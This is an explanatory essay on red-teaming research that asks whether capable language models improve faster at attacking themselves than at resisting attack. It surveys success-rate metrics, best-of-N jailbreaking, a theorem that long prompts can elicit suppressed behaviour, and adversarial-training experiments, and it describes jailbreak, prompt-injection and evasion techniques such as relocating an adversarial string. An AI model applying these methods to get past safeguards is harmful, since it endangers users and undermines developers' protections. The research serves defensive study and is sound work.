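# Does a more capable AI model become better at attacking itself than at resisting attack?

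## How attack strength and robustness are measured

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply, and people attack it with text. Some word a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Others plant instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to write these attacks, and more capable models are mostly better at this. They may also be harder to attack. Which of the two gains is larger matters to the companies that build the models, because they increasingly use models to look for weaknesses in models.

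Suppose a developer tests its newest model before release by having it attack itself. The model writes one attack for each of 1,000 harmful requests, another program judges the replies, and 20 attacks succeed. The 2% success rate could mean that the model is hard to break, but it could also mean that the model is a poor attacker, that it is a good attacker but held back because its training taught it to refuse this kind of work, or that the judging program missed some successes. Someone who makes more than one attempt per request, or who uses next year's model, may also do far better against the same target.

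### Kinds of attack, kinds of defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on building a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal when it works on at least three quarters of its 72 test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

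In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, and those instructions divert the model from the user's task. For example, a model sorting a person's email might read a message containing such instructions and send private files to the attacker's server.

Robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour when someone tries to break it. Developers test this by attacking their own systems before others do, a practice known as red-teaming. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. *STAR* (2024) uses the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which red-teaming means testing an AI system methodically to find out whether it has dangerous abilities,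 gives harmful answers or puts infrastructure at risk.

In adversarial training, a developer trains the model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in rounds of 1,000 examples each. If the attacker also learns over the rounds, so that each side improves by competing with the other, the procedure is called self-play.

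Measured robustness can also depend on whether the attack is adaptive or fixed. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence, while a fixed attack is used as is. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences more than 90% of the time. The original reports on those defences had put the failure rate near zero.

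### What a success rate counts

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). It can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test cases in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works, and the two can differ greatly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for strong prompt injections against an older Anthropic model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

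If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is only 63%, presumably because attacks succeed quickly in some cases and fail all hundred times in others. Testers therefore have to run all hundred attempts, because they can't calculate the hundred-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate.

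In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) let an attacking model try up to 25 prompts per harmful request. Their attack success rate over all attempts, ASR@25, counts a success if any of the prompts works. Their single-attempt rate, ASR@1, counts only the prompt that a judging model ranks highest in the batch, which need not be the first one written. Better judges raised ASR@1 but barely changed ASR@25, so ASR@1 depends on skill at picking the best attack as well as skill at writing attacks. An attacker who can try all 25 prompts doesn't need the picking skill.

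A person or, more often, a program must also decide what counts as success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automatic evaluators from the research literature on the same replies from two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under a single type of attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. When one author labeled the replies by hand, the rates for the two models were 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to show which was weaker. One classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while another reversed the ranking, with 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3. The second classifier had flagged 32 refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons.

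At a rate as low as the developer's 2%, the choice of evaluator can shift the score as much as a real change in the model would.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that 6,000 failed injection attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attackers like the ones who tried is below about 0.05%, but the result does not limit the rate for better attackers.

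### Attackers, targets and the diagonal

Every such test has an attacker, the model or person that writes the attack, and a target, the model that receives it. When several models each serve as both attacker and target, the results form a square table. In the invented example below, model A is the least capable and model C the most. Each cell gives the attack success rate for one pairing, and every pairing has the same number of attempts.

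| Attacker (rows) / target (columns) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **40%** | 25% | 10% |
| B | 60% | **40%** | 20% |
| C | 80% | 60% | **40%** |

The attack success rate rises down each column because more capable models write better attacks, and falls from left to right along each row because more capable models resist attacks better. The diagonal shows self-attack success, the rate when each model attacks itself, which stays at 40%.

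With the other six cells unchanged, the diagonal could rise (30%, 40%, 50%) or fall (50%, 40%, 30%) instead of staying flat, and every column would still rise and every row would still fall. So even if we know for certain that better models both attack better and resist better, we can't infer from that whether self-attack success will rise, fall or stay flat as models improve.

What decides it is the size of the two gains. Write s(X, Y) for the success rate of attacker X against target Y. Then the step from A attacking itself to B attacking itself is:

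s(B, B) − s(A, A) = [s(B, A) − s(A, A)] − [s(B, A) − s(B, B)]

The first bracket is the gain in attack and the second is the gain in defence. In the table both are 20 points, so they cancel. If the stronger target is introduced before the stronger attacker, the rate goes from 40% to 25% and back to 40%, so each gain is 15 points. The net change is the same in either order, but the size of the gain in attack depends on the target it is measured against.

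Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and fitted a curve that predicts attack success from the capability gap, which is the attacker's general capability minus the target's in benchmark scores. The strongest models in the study, closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were used only as targets, so there are no results for how well they attack themselves.

The two papers that opened up this line of work, both from 2022, each covered a small piece of such a table. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, filled in something like one row. Their attackers were people: 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The targets came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and in four types. Models that had gone through reinforcement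 learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew. The other three types showed no trend with size:

- plain language models;
- models with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- models that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the least harmful.

The models that drafted sixteen replies were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because their replies were evasive. Increasing model size alone did not improve robustness in this experiment.

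Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, against itself in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One copy wrote half a million questions, and another, prompted to act as a chatbot, answered them. A smaller classifier flagged the offensive answers, which made up 3.7% of the total (18,444 cases). The researchers then trained the attacking copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of these new questions contained the word "invisible", as in what one would do if invisible. The attack succeeded often by repeatedly exploiting one weakness, so it was a poor survey of the target's faults.

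Perez and colleagues also listed the advantages each side has. An outside attacker needs only one success, while the developer must defend against every possible attack, and attacks that work on one model often work on another. The developer can see the model's internals and training data, query it without limit, and act first. It can also use the target itself as the attacker. The team expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find. In one example, the attacking copy of Gopher asked for a particular organisation's email address, which the answering copy had memorised.

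### What "attacking itself" can mean

Gopher's rate rose more than tenfold although the target did not change. A self-attack success rate therefore means little unless the developer states which version of the model did the attacking. It could be any of three versions, and people use the term "self-red-teaming" for all three.

A developer can measure attack strength by asking the version of the model that customers will get to write attacks. Models with safety training typically refuse to take part in red-teaming, as Panfilov and colleagues note, so a low success rate may reflect refusals more than inability. The test is still useful because an outsider who has only the public version runs into the same refusals. But the outsider may find a way around them or use another model that doesn't refuse.

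One kind of attacker is a copy of the model without safeguards. The developer makes it by training the model a little further to remove its refusals, while leaving its other abilities as they were. Panfilov and colleagues did this to all 22 of their attackers so that refusals would not confuse the comparison. The result is closer to what the model could do as an attacker if it tried. In 2022 the distinction between copies with and without safeguards hardly arose, since Gopher's main safeguard was the prompt that made it a chatbot, and the attacking copy ran without that prompt.

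**A descendant trained to attack.** The developer starts from one of its models and rewards it for successful attacks. Examples are the second version of the Gopher attacker and the far larger attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which learned by self-play. The descendant can only loosely be called "the same model" as the target, because it has had practice that the target never had. Its success rate reflects both the attack training and any ability it inherited from the original model.

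The three probably rank in that order, from weakest to strongest, so a developer whose released model fails to break itself has passed the easiest test.

### Units for "faster"

Gains in attack and defence can be compared only if they are measured in the same unit. Suppose a new model's attacks succeed 20 percentage points more often than its predecessor's, and the new model costs twice as much to break. We can't tell from these figures whether attack or defence improved faster, because one gain is in percentage points and the other is in dollars. Researchers use three units that cover both.

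The simplest measure is how often a model succeeds in attacking itself. If this rate rises across successive models tested under the same rules, attack is improving faster than resistance. However, this measure ignores effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe two models, one that complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another that complies only on the tenth. Both score 100% if ten attempts are allowed.

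The second unit is the money, queries or computation needed to break a model. Classical computer security has long rated systems this way, by their "work factor". If each new model takes more of these to break with the best attackers of its own day, defence is gaining. Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they cover only fixed attacks that do not adapt to the target's replies. The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a minimum cost for those models.

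Counting computation instead of dollars avoids fluctuations in hardware prices, but it can make larger models look more robust than they are. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the arithmetic operations an attack needs to reach 50% success. For one attack that uses the target's internals, the figure rose from 20 trillion operations on a small Qwen2.5 model to 400 trillion on a version with fourteen times the parameters. Most of that twentyfold increase comes from the extra computation needed to run the larger model, which this attack does more than a hundred times at every step.

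The third unit is an exchange rate between the attacker's compute and the defender's, which measures the offence-defence balance. Howe and colleagues asked how much more compute an attacker needs to keep its success rate constant when the defender uses more for adversarial training. The exchange rate is the slope of the line when the attacker's compute is plotted against the defender's, both on logarithmic scales. At a slope of 1, the attacker must double its compute to offset a doubling of the defender's. At a slope of 0.5, it needs only 41% more, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. Any slope below 1 favours the attacker as both sides' compute grows.

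The slope measures only growth. The defender uses compute once, for training that protects every later use of the model, while the attacker in these experiments uses more compute for each input it attacks. Even when the slope favors the attacker, the defender can still use far less compute per attack, because its training is spread across all those uses.

Different units can also lead to different conclusions about the same models. In the invented table, each model's attacks on itself succeed 40% of the time. If an attempt with model C as both attacker and target costs ten times as much as one with model A in both roles, the success rate shows attack and defence keeping level, but breaking C with its own attacks costs ten times as many dollars as breaking A did. That tenfold difference lasts only until the price of running C falls.

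## Theoretical reasons why attack or defence might gain faster

There are several arguments that either attack or defence should gain faster than the other. Some concern language models directly, while others come from image classification, software security and military studies.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula given earlier. A model that resists 99% of attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

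Repetition helps the attacker at every level of capability, but that doesn't mean attack gains faster than defence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs about 0.69/*p* attempts for an even chance of success, which is 69 when *p* is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker has to spend ten times as much. If attempts also become ten times cheaper over the same period, the attacker's total cost stays the same.

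As Gray Swan's prompt injection figures suggested, the formula fails when requests differ in difficulty. If two of 100 harmful requests succeed half the time and the other 98 never do, the average *p* is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has succeeded on two of them, not the 63 the formula gives.

Real sets of requests fall between these extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that makes small random changes to a harmful request and keeps sending new versions until one gets a harmful reply. Of 159 requests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% when asked once with no changes, 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, a model that complied with 41% within 100 attempts would have complied with 99.5% within 1,000.

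The results roughly fitted a power law, −log(ASR) = *aN*^−*b*, where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The two larger figures for Sonnet imply a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −log(ASR). When most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is close to the share that have not.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this slow curve in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The failure rate on each request falls exponentially, as the formula predicts, but after *k* attempts the requests still unbroken are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*k*. If the share of requests with a *p* below a small *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to *k*^−*b*, which is a power law. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law only if the set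 has such a tail of very hard requests. Meta's Llama 3 8B had no such tail, since every request succeeded within the budget, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can quickly collect the easy ones, but an attacker who wants a particular answer may find that it is among the hardest to get. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because Hughes and colleagues found that the order of difficulty of requests was similar across most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

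The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The method that did worse with one attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A ranking of attackers based on single attempts may therefore not hold when they can make many attempts.

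Studies differ on the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that injected adversarial text can turn the slow growth into exponential growth. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and found no fixed exponent. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Biroli's curve did become exponential at the end, but this was an artefact of using only 400 requests. Once the hardest request is nearly the only one left, the curve follows that request.

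If Biroli is right about the drift, a power law fitted to a small test underestimates how well a persistent attacker will do. Hughes and colleagues had noticed a similar bias, in which forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. The absolute rates in Biroli's experiment are less reliable than the shape of the curve, because a human audit of one model's replies found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judging program were harmful. A stricter judge still gave the same kind of curve.

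This reasoning assumes that the attempts differ. If an attacker repeatedly sends the same text to a model that always gives the same reply, that amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends that testers count the distinct replies and report that number alongside the number of attempts.

### Behaviour that training suppresses without removing

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) gives an argument for attack that does not depend on luck. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

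They treat the model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad component has a small weight α, so an ordinary user hardly ever meets it. A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever component was likelier to have produced it. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the two components apart. The odds start near α and reach even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees a prompt of length

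(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

which brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the level set for the bad component, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The logarithm puts defenders at a disadvantage. For traits such as disagreeableness in Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. At the low end of both ranges, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, yet a prompt of four or five sentences is enough for an ε of 0.1. If that component were a million times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than three extra sentences. If the developer instead draws 100 replies and shows only the best behaved, the attacker needs less than one extra sentence.

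Training might even help the attacker. In Llama 2, β was about five times higher after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before, which suggests that the training made bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. Wolf and colleagues left this as a conjecture.

How much the theorem tells us depends on its assumptions:

- The model really does behave like such a mixture, and the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt.
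- The two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes.
- The model's weights are frozen, and nothing else intervenes, such as a filter on its output or a limit on prompt length.

Nobody can separate the two components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in. The ordinary model started behaving badly after roughly the predicted three sentences. However, this tested the model's manner rather than its dangerous knowledge, and a prompt can't draw out instructions that the model never learned.

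The theorem also has no term for capability. A more capable model might have a smaller α, which lengthens the prompt, or a larger β, which shortens it. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that attacks will continue to exist, but not that they will become easier to find.

### What robustness costs in data and parameters

Two results from learning theory suggest that robustness is harder to achieve than accuracy. Both concern classifiers that an attacker tries to fool with small changes to the input.

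Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied points in *d* dimensions that belong to one of two overlapping round clouds. In their setting, a single labelled example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to a small amount ε, the number of examples needed rises to roughly ε²√*d*, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor (√*d* is 100 when *d* is 10,000). With too few examples, any learning method does about as badly as guessing against this attacker. The rule learned from one example has a small error in every coordinate. These errors largely cancel on ordinary points, but an attacker can shift every coordinate in the direction that makes them add up.

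In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, resisting attack took no extra training examples once the classifier rounded each coordinate before using it, so the need for extra examples depends on the kind of data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained to resist attacks classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, although it had classified the attacked training images almost perfectly.

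Much of the extra data can be unlabelled, which makes it cheaper to collect. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. Unlabelled examples help because a classifier can learn to give stable answers without knowing which answers are right. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more data reduces a robustly trained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

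The other result comes from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), which examines how many parameters a model needs to fit *n* noisy data points in *d* dimensions. About *n* are enough if the model's output can jump when the input barely moves, but a smooth fit needs about *nd*. The steepest slope of a model that fits the data must be at least on the order of √(*nd*/*p*), where *p* is now the number of parameters rather than a probability.

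Bubeck and Sellke compared this with an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, a comparison they call highly speculative. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Their law suggests between 1 and 10 million parameters, depending on how many dimensions the images really have, while the classical rule of one parameter per data point suggests tens of thousands. The law rests on an assumption about how the data is spread, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that, without that assumption, a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough.

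If anything, these results favour defence as models grow, because developers add data and parameters with each generation, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that attackers have the upper hand. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. And if the training data grows in proportion to the parameters, *n*/*p* stays the same and so does the bound.

These proofs describe a setting very different from that of language models. Their attacker can change numbers only by a limited amount, and the correct answer stays the same, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can replace the whole text, and the correct response may depend on who is asking and why. It is also unclear what *n* and *d* would be for a model that learns to predict the next word and then learns to refuse. Finally, both results compare a model's robustness with its accuracy, and neither includes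 its skill at writing attacks.

### What the developer has on its side

A company that runs its model on its own servers can do much more than set *p* once and wait, which is all the repeated-attempts formula covers.

The company can also monitor traffic, since a hundred failed attempts on one theme don't look like normal use. If *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, but only about 10% if the company closes the account after ten. The attacker can open more accounts, but that takes time and money and leaves more traces.

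The defender can add layers. Suppose a separate filter stops nine out of ten of the attacks that would have worked on the model. Then *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a success within 100 attempts again falls to about 10%. Like the attacker's arithmetic, this calculation assumes independence. If the filter is closely related to the model, text that gets past one may well get past the other, and the filter adds less protection than the multiplication suggests.

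The developer can also patch a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas traditional software stays vulnerable until its users install an update. Before release, the developer can attack the model in private, fix the weaknesses it finds and attack it again, for as long as it is willing to delay the release.

After a model is released, the attacker moves last and can take as long as they like to study a finished defence. Adaptive attacks got past the twelve published defences described above in this way. If the model's weights are public, the developer loses most of its advantages, because it can't see traffic, force anyone to use a filter, or recall the copies.

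The remaining argument for defence is the only one that depends directly on the model's own capability. Many jailbreaks disguise a request, and a model that understands what people are after should recognise the real request more often. Many prompt injections rely on a model confusing the text it is reading with instructions from the person it is working for, and a model that keeps track of whose instructions take priority should be harder to divert. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Panfilov and colleagues, reports that attack success drops once the target is more capable than the attacker, which fits this argument.

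But better understanding also makes new attacks possible. A model that can't read a cipher is safe from requests written in one. A more capable model can read them, which makes it less safe unless its training to refuse carries over to enciphered text. A model that understands intent better is also a better attacker, because it can anticipate what a target will notice. So this argument is a good reason to expect robustness to rise with capability, but not to expect it to rise faster than skill at attacking.

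### When both sides invest more

Military scholars have long asked whether technology favours offence or defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when the technology stays the same but both sides spend more. They argue that in several cases the extra spending favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example concerns software flaws that the defender has not yet discovered. A system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*, also at random. Each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of still being open, so the attacker can expect to hold *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. With 100 flaws in the system, the formula gives these numbers:

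| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker makes equal effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes double the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so when both work harder, the attacker has more flaws to exploit that the defender has missed. At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and eventually even an attacker who works twice as hard has none left to exploit.

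Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be safe there. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower investment, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. The attacker's overall success must depend on success at individual points, so that even one breach matters and an attacker who makes none fails.

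Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has some chance of missing, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Firing ever more interceptors would not make a ship impenetrable, because they would start to get in each other's way. More investment on both sides therefore favours the attacker at every level of investment.

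For language models, the third and fourth conditions clearly hold. The first holds only in part, because training a model on an attack makes that attack less likely to work but may not rule it out, whereas fixing a software flaw removes it.

The second condition matters most. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens, too many for any developer to cover one by one. But attacks come in families. The trained copy of Gopher relied mostly on one weakness, and a single repair might have made the model resistant to most of its questions. If training on a few attacks from a family protects against the rest, the developer only has to cover each family, and there may be few enough families to do that. Otherwise, some attacks will always remain uncovered.

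New flaws also keep appearing. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave these out of their software model, but note that in the long run defence wins only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear. Each new language model has its own weaknesses, and each new ability, such as reading images or using a browser, gives attackers another way in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a similar forecast for ordinary software by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to lead to more products to defend, and more complex ones, but also to help people design safer systems.

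The model also assumes that both sides' efforts grow together, which may not hold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), critical industries hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while attackers do not. In an illustrative calculation, *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the number of open vulnerabilities grows substantially if AI speeds up attackers and defenders don't use it.

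Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defenders benefit when attackers find the same flaws they do, and that this overlap may be greater with automated tools than with human experts working in their own ways. If a developer has used a model to attack itself, outsiders who attack it with the same model will tend to find flaws the developer has already fixed. The defender's advantage shrinks when outsiders use a different model or add their own ideas.

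Each attempt to attack a language model, like each missile, has some chance of getting through, but safety training works against every attempt, whereas an interceptor can destroy only one missile. Suppose the attacker and the developer each spend *x*, the number of attempts is proportional to the attacker's spending, and the developer's spending makes each attempt's chance of success proportional to *x*^−*c*. The expected number of successes is then proportional to *x*^(1 − *c*), which grows with spending if *c* is below 1 and shrinks if it is above 1. If the developer's spending instead lowers the chance exponentially, expected successes first rise and then fall, as they do with software flaws, even though the developer never finds every weakness. Theory does not determine *c*, but the exchange rate that Howe and colleagues measured between the attacker's compute and the defender's is an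 estimate of it for one defence, adversarial training.

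## Experiments that scale the compute of attacker and defender

To measure that exchange rate, Howe and colleagues attacked and defended open models of many sizes from two families under the same rules. The Pythia models (tested at 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) are research models that share one design and one set of training data. The Qwen2.5 models (tested at 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters), from the Chinese company Alibaba, are more capable and closer to a commercial product.

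For six of the seven tasks, the team turned each model into a classifier, which reads a text and picks one of two labels, instead of testing jailbreaks. They did this because a classifier's answer is plainly right or wrong and even a very small model can do the job. Two of these tasks used ordinary text, asking whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. Two asked which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or more harmless, and two tested a simple rule, such as whether two passwords matched or which of two words was longer. The seventh task measured whether Qwen2.5's chat models would refuse harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set. An attack counted as a success only if the model had given the right answer before the attack.

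All three attacks add a string of text to the input. One tries random strings, GCG uses the target's internals to improve the string step by step, and BEAST searches for a string using only the target's outputs. None of them depends on a capable language model, so the attacker in these experiments can use more compute but can't become more skilled. The results show what each side gains from more compute, which is only part of what we need to know about models that attack models.

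### Size and attack compute before any defence

Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and on the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

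The refusal task was the exception, because every increase in size made Qwen2.5 harder to attack on it. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already gone through safety training, and larger models learn more from it. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar split in 2022, when only the models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger.

More attack compute helped the attacker far more dependably. When the researchers plotted the odds of success against the attacker's compute, both on logarithmic scales, they could fit straight lines, which correspond to

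ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^*b* · κ^*a*

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's compute as a share of what it cost to pretrain the model, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. While ρ is small it is roughly proportional to κ^*a*, so doubling the compute multiplies the success rate by 2^*a*. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, *a* was a little smaller for larger models, so extra compute gained the attacker less. On the word-length task, random strings showed the opposite trend.

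### Adding adversarial training

The defence was a loop, which the researchers ran separately for each model and task:

1. Attack 200 examples from the original training data, using the model as it currently stands, and add the results to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from data that nobody has attacked.
3. Train the model on those 1,000 examples.
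4. Save a copy for testing and go back to the first step.

Once the pool held more than 800 examples, the sampling favoured recent attacks and those the model handled worst. The attacks also became stronger during training, from 8 steps of GCG to 64, because a partly trained model resists weak attacks so well that it learns little from them. To keep the total compute similar, the largest Pythia model went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60.

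On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. In one comparison on spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute worked half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. The attack still used a lot of compute, about a tenth as much on a single email as the defender had used on all of that adversarial training.

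Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer training examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute overall, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. Where larger models started with a lead over smaller ones, they kept it during training but did not extend it.

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks they had not met, to see how far the robustness carried over.

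| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Small models improved, from above 95% attack success to below 75%; large models improved less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string nine tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small models improved slowly or stopped improving |
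| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No model was reliably robust |

The last row is the most worrying for a developer, although it comes from a single run per model. The attack used the same method that the models had trained on, and moving the string to the other end of the input was enough to get around the defence. In the row above, larger models generalised further than smaller ones, so the defence may cover a wider range of attacks as models grow, but a capable attacker can also try attacks less like those used in training.

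### The exchange rate between the two sides

Each copy saved during the loop gives one point on Howe and colleagues' main graph. Its horizontal position is *D*, the compute the defender has used on adversarial training up to then. Its vertical position is *A*, the compute that GCG needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. With both axes logarithmic, a straight line through the points for one model size corresponds to

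*A* = *C* · *D*^*s*

where *s* is the slope, the exchange rate defined earlier, and *C* sets the height of the line. The slope was below 1 at every size, which favours the attacker: the ratio *A*/*D* equals *C* · *D*^(*s* − 1), which shrinks as *D* grows.

Larger models had lines further up and to the left, which means a higher *C*. A developer who uses a larger model with each increase in training compute therefore raises both *C* and *D*, which increases the compute an attacker needs.

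Howe and colleagues put no numbers on the slopes, so this example uses *s* = 0.5 and invented values of *C*, purely as an illustration:

| Model | *C* | Defender's compute *D* | Attacker's compute *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Small | 1 | 400 | 20 |
| Large | 2 | 400 | 40 |
| Large | 3 | 400 | 60 |

With the small model, four times the training only doubles the compute the attacker needs. If the developer also moves to a larger model with a *C* of 2, the attacker needs four times the compute, and neither side gains. With a *C* of 3, the attacker needs six times the compute, and defence gains. In general, defence gains if *C* grows faster than *D*^(1 − *s*).

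But part of the rise in *C* is automatic. Every attack step and every training example takes more compute on a larger model, roughly in proportion to its size. Suppose the large model has four times the parameters of the small one, and the same number of attack steps breaks it after the same number of training rounds. Then both sides' compute quadruples, from 100 and 10 to 400 and 40, which is the row where *C* is 2. So a higher *C* is not enough to show that larger models resist attack better; the attacker must also need more steps.

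Larger Pythia models took more steps to break than smaller ones and remained harder to break throughout adversarial training, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage in the long run if the trend in their graph continues. That would match the later stage of the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The graph shows Pythia on the spam task, so the forecast rests mostly on the older and weaker of the two families.

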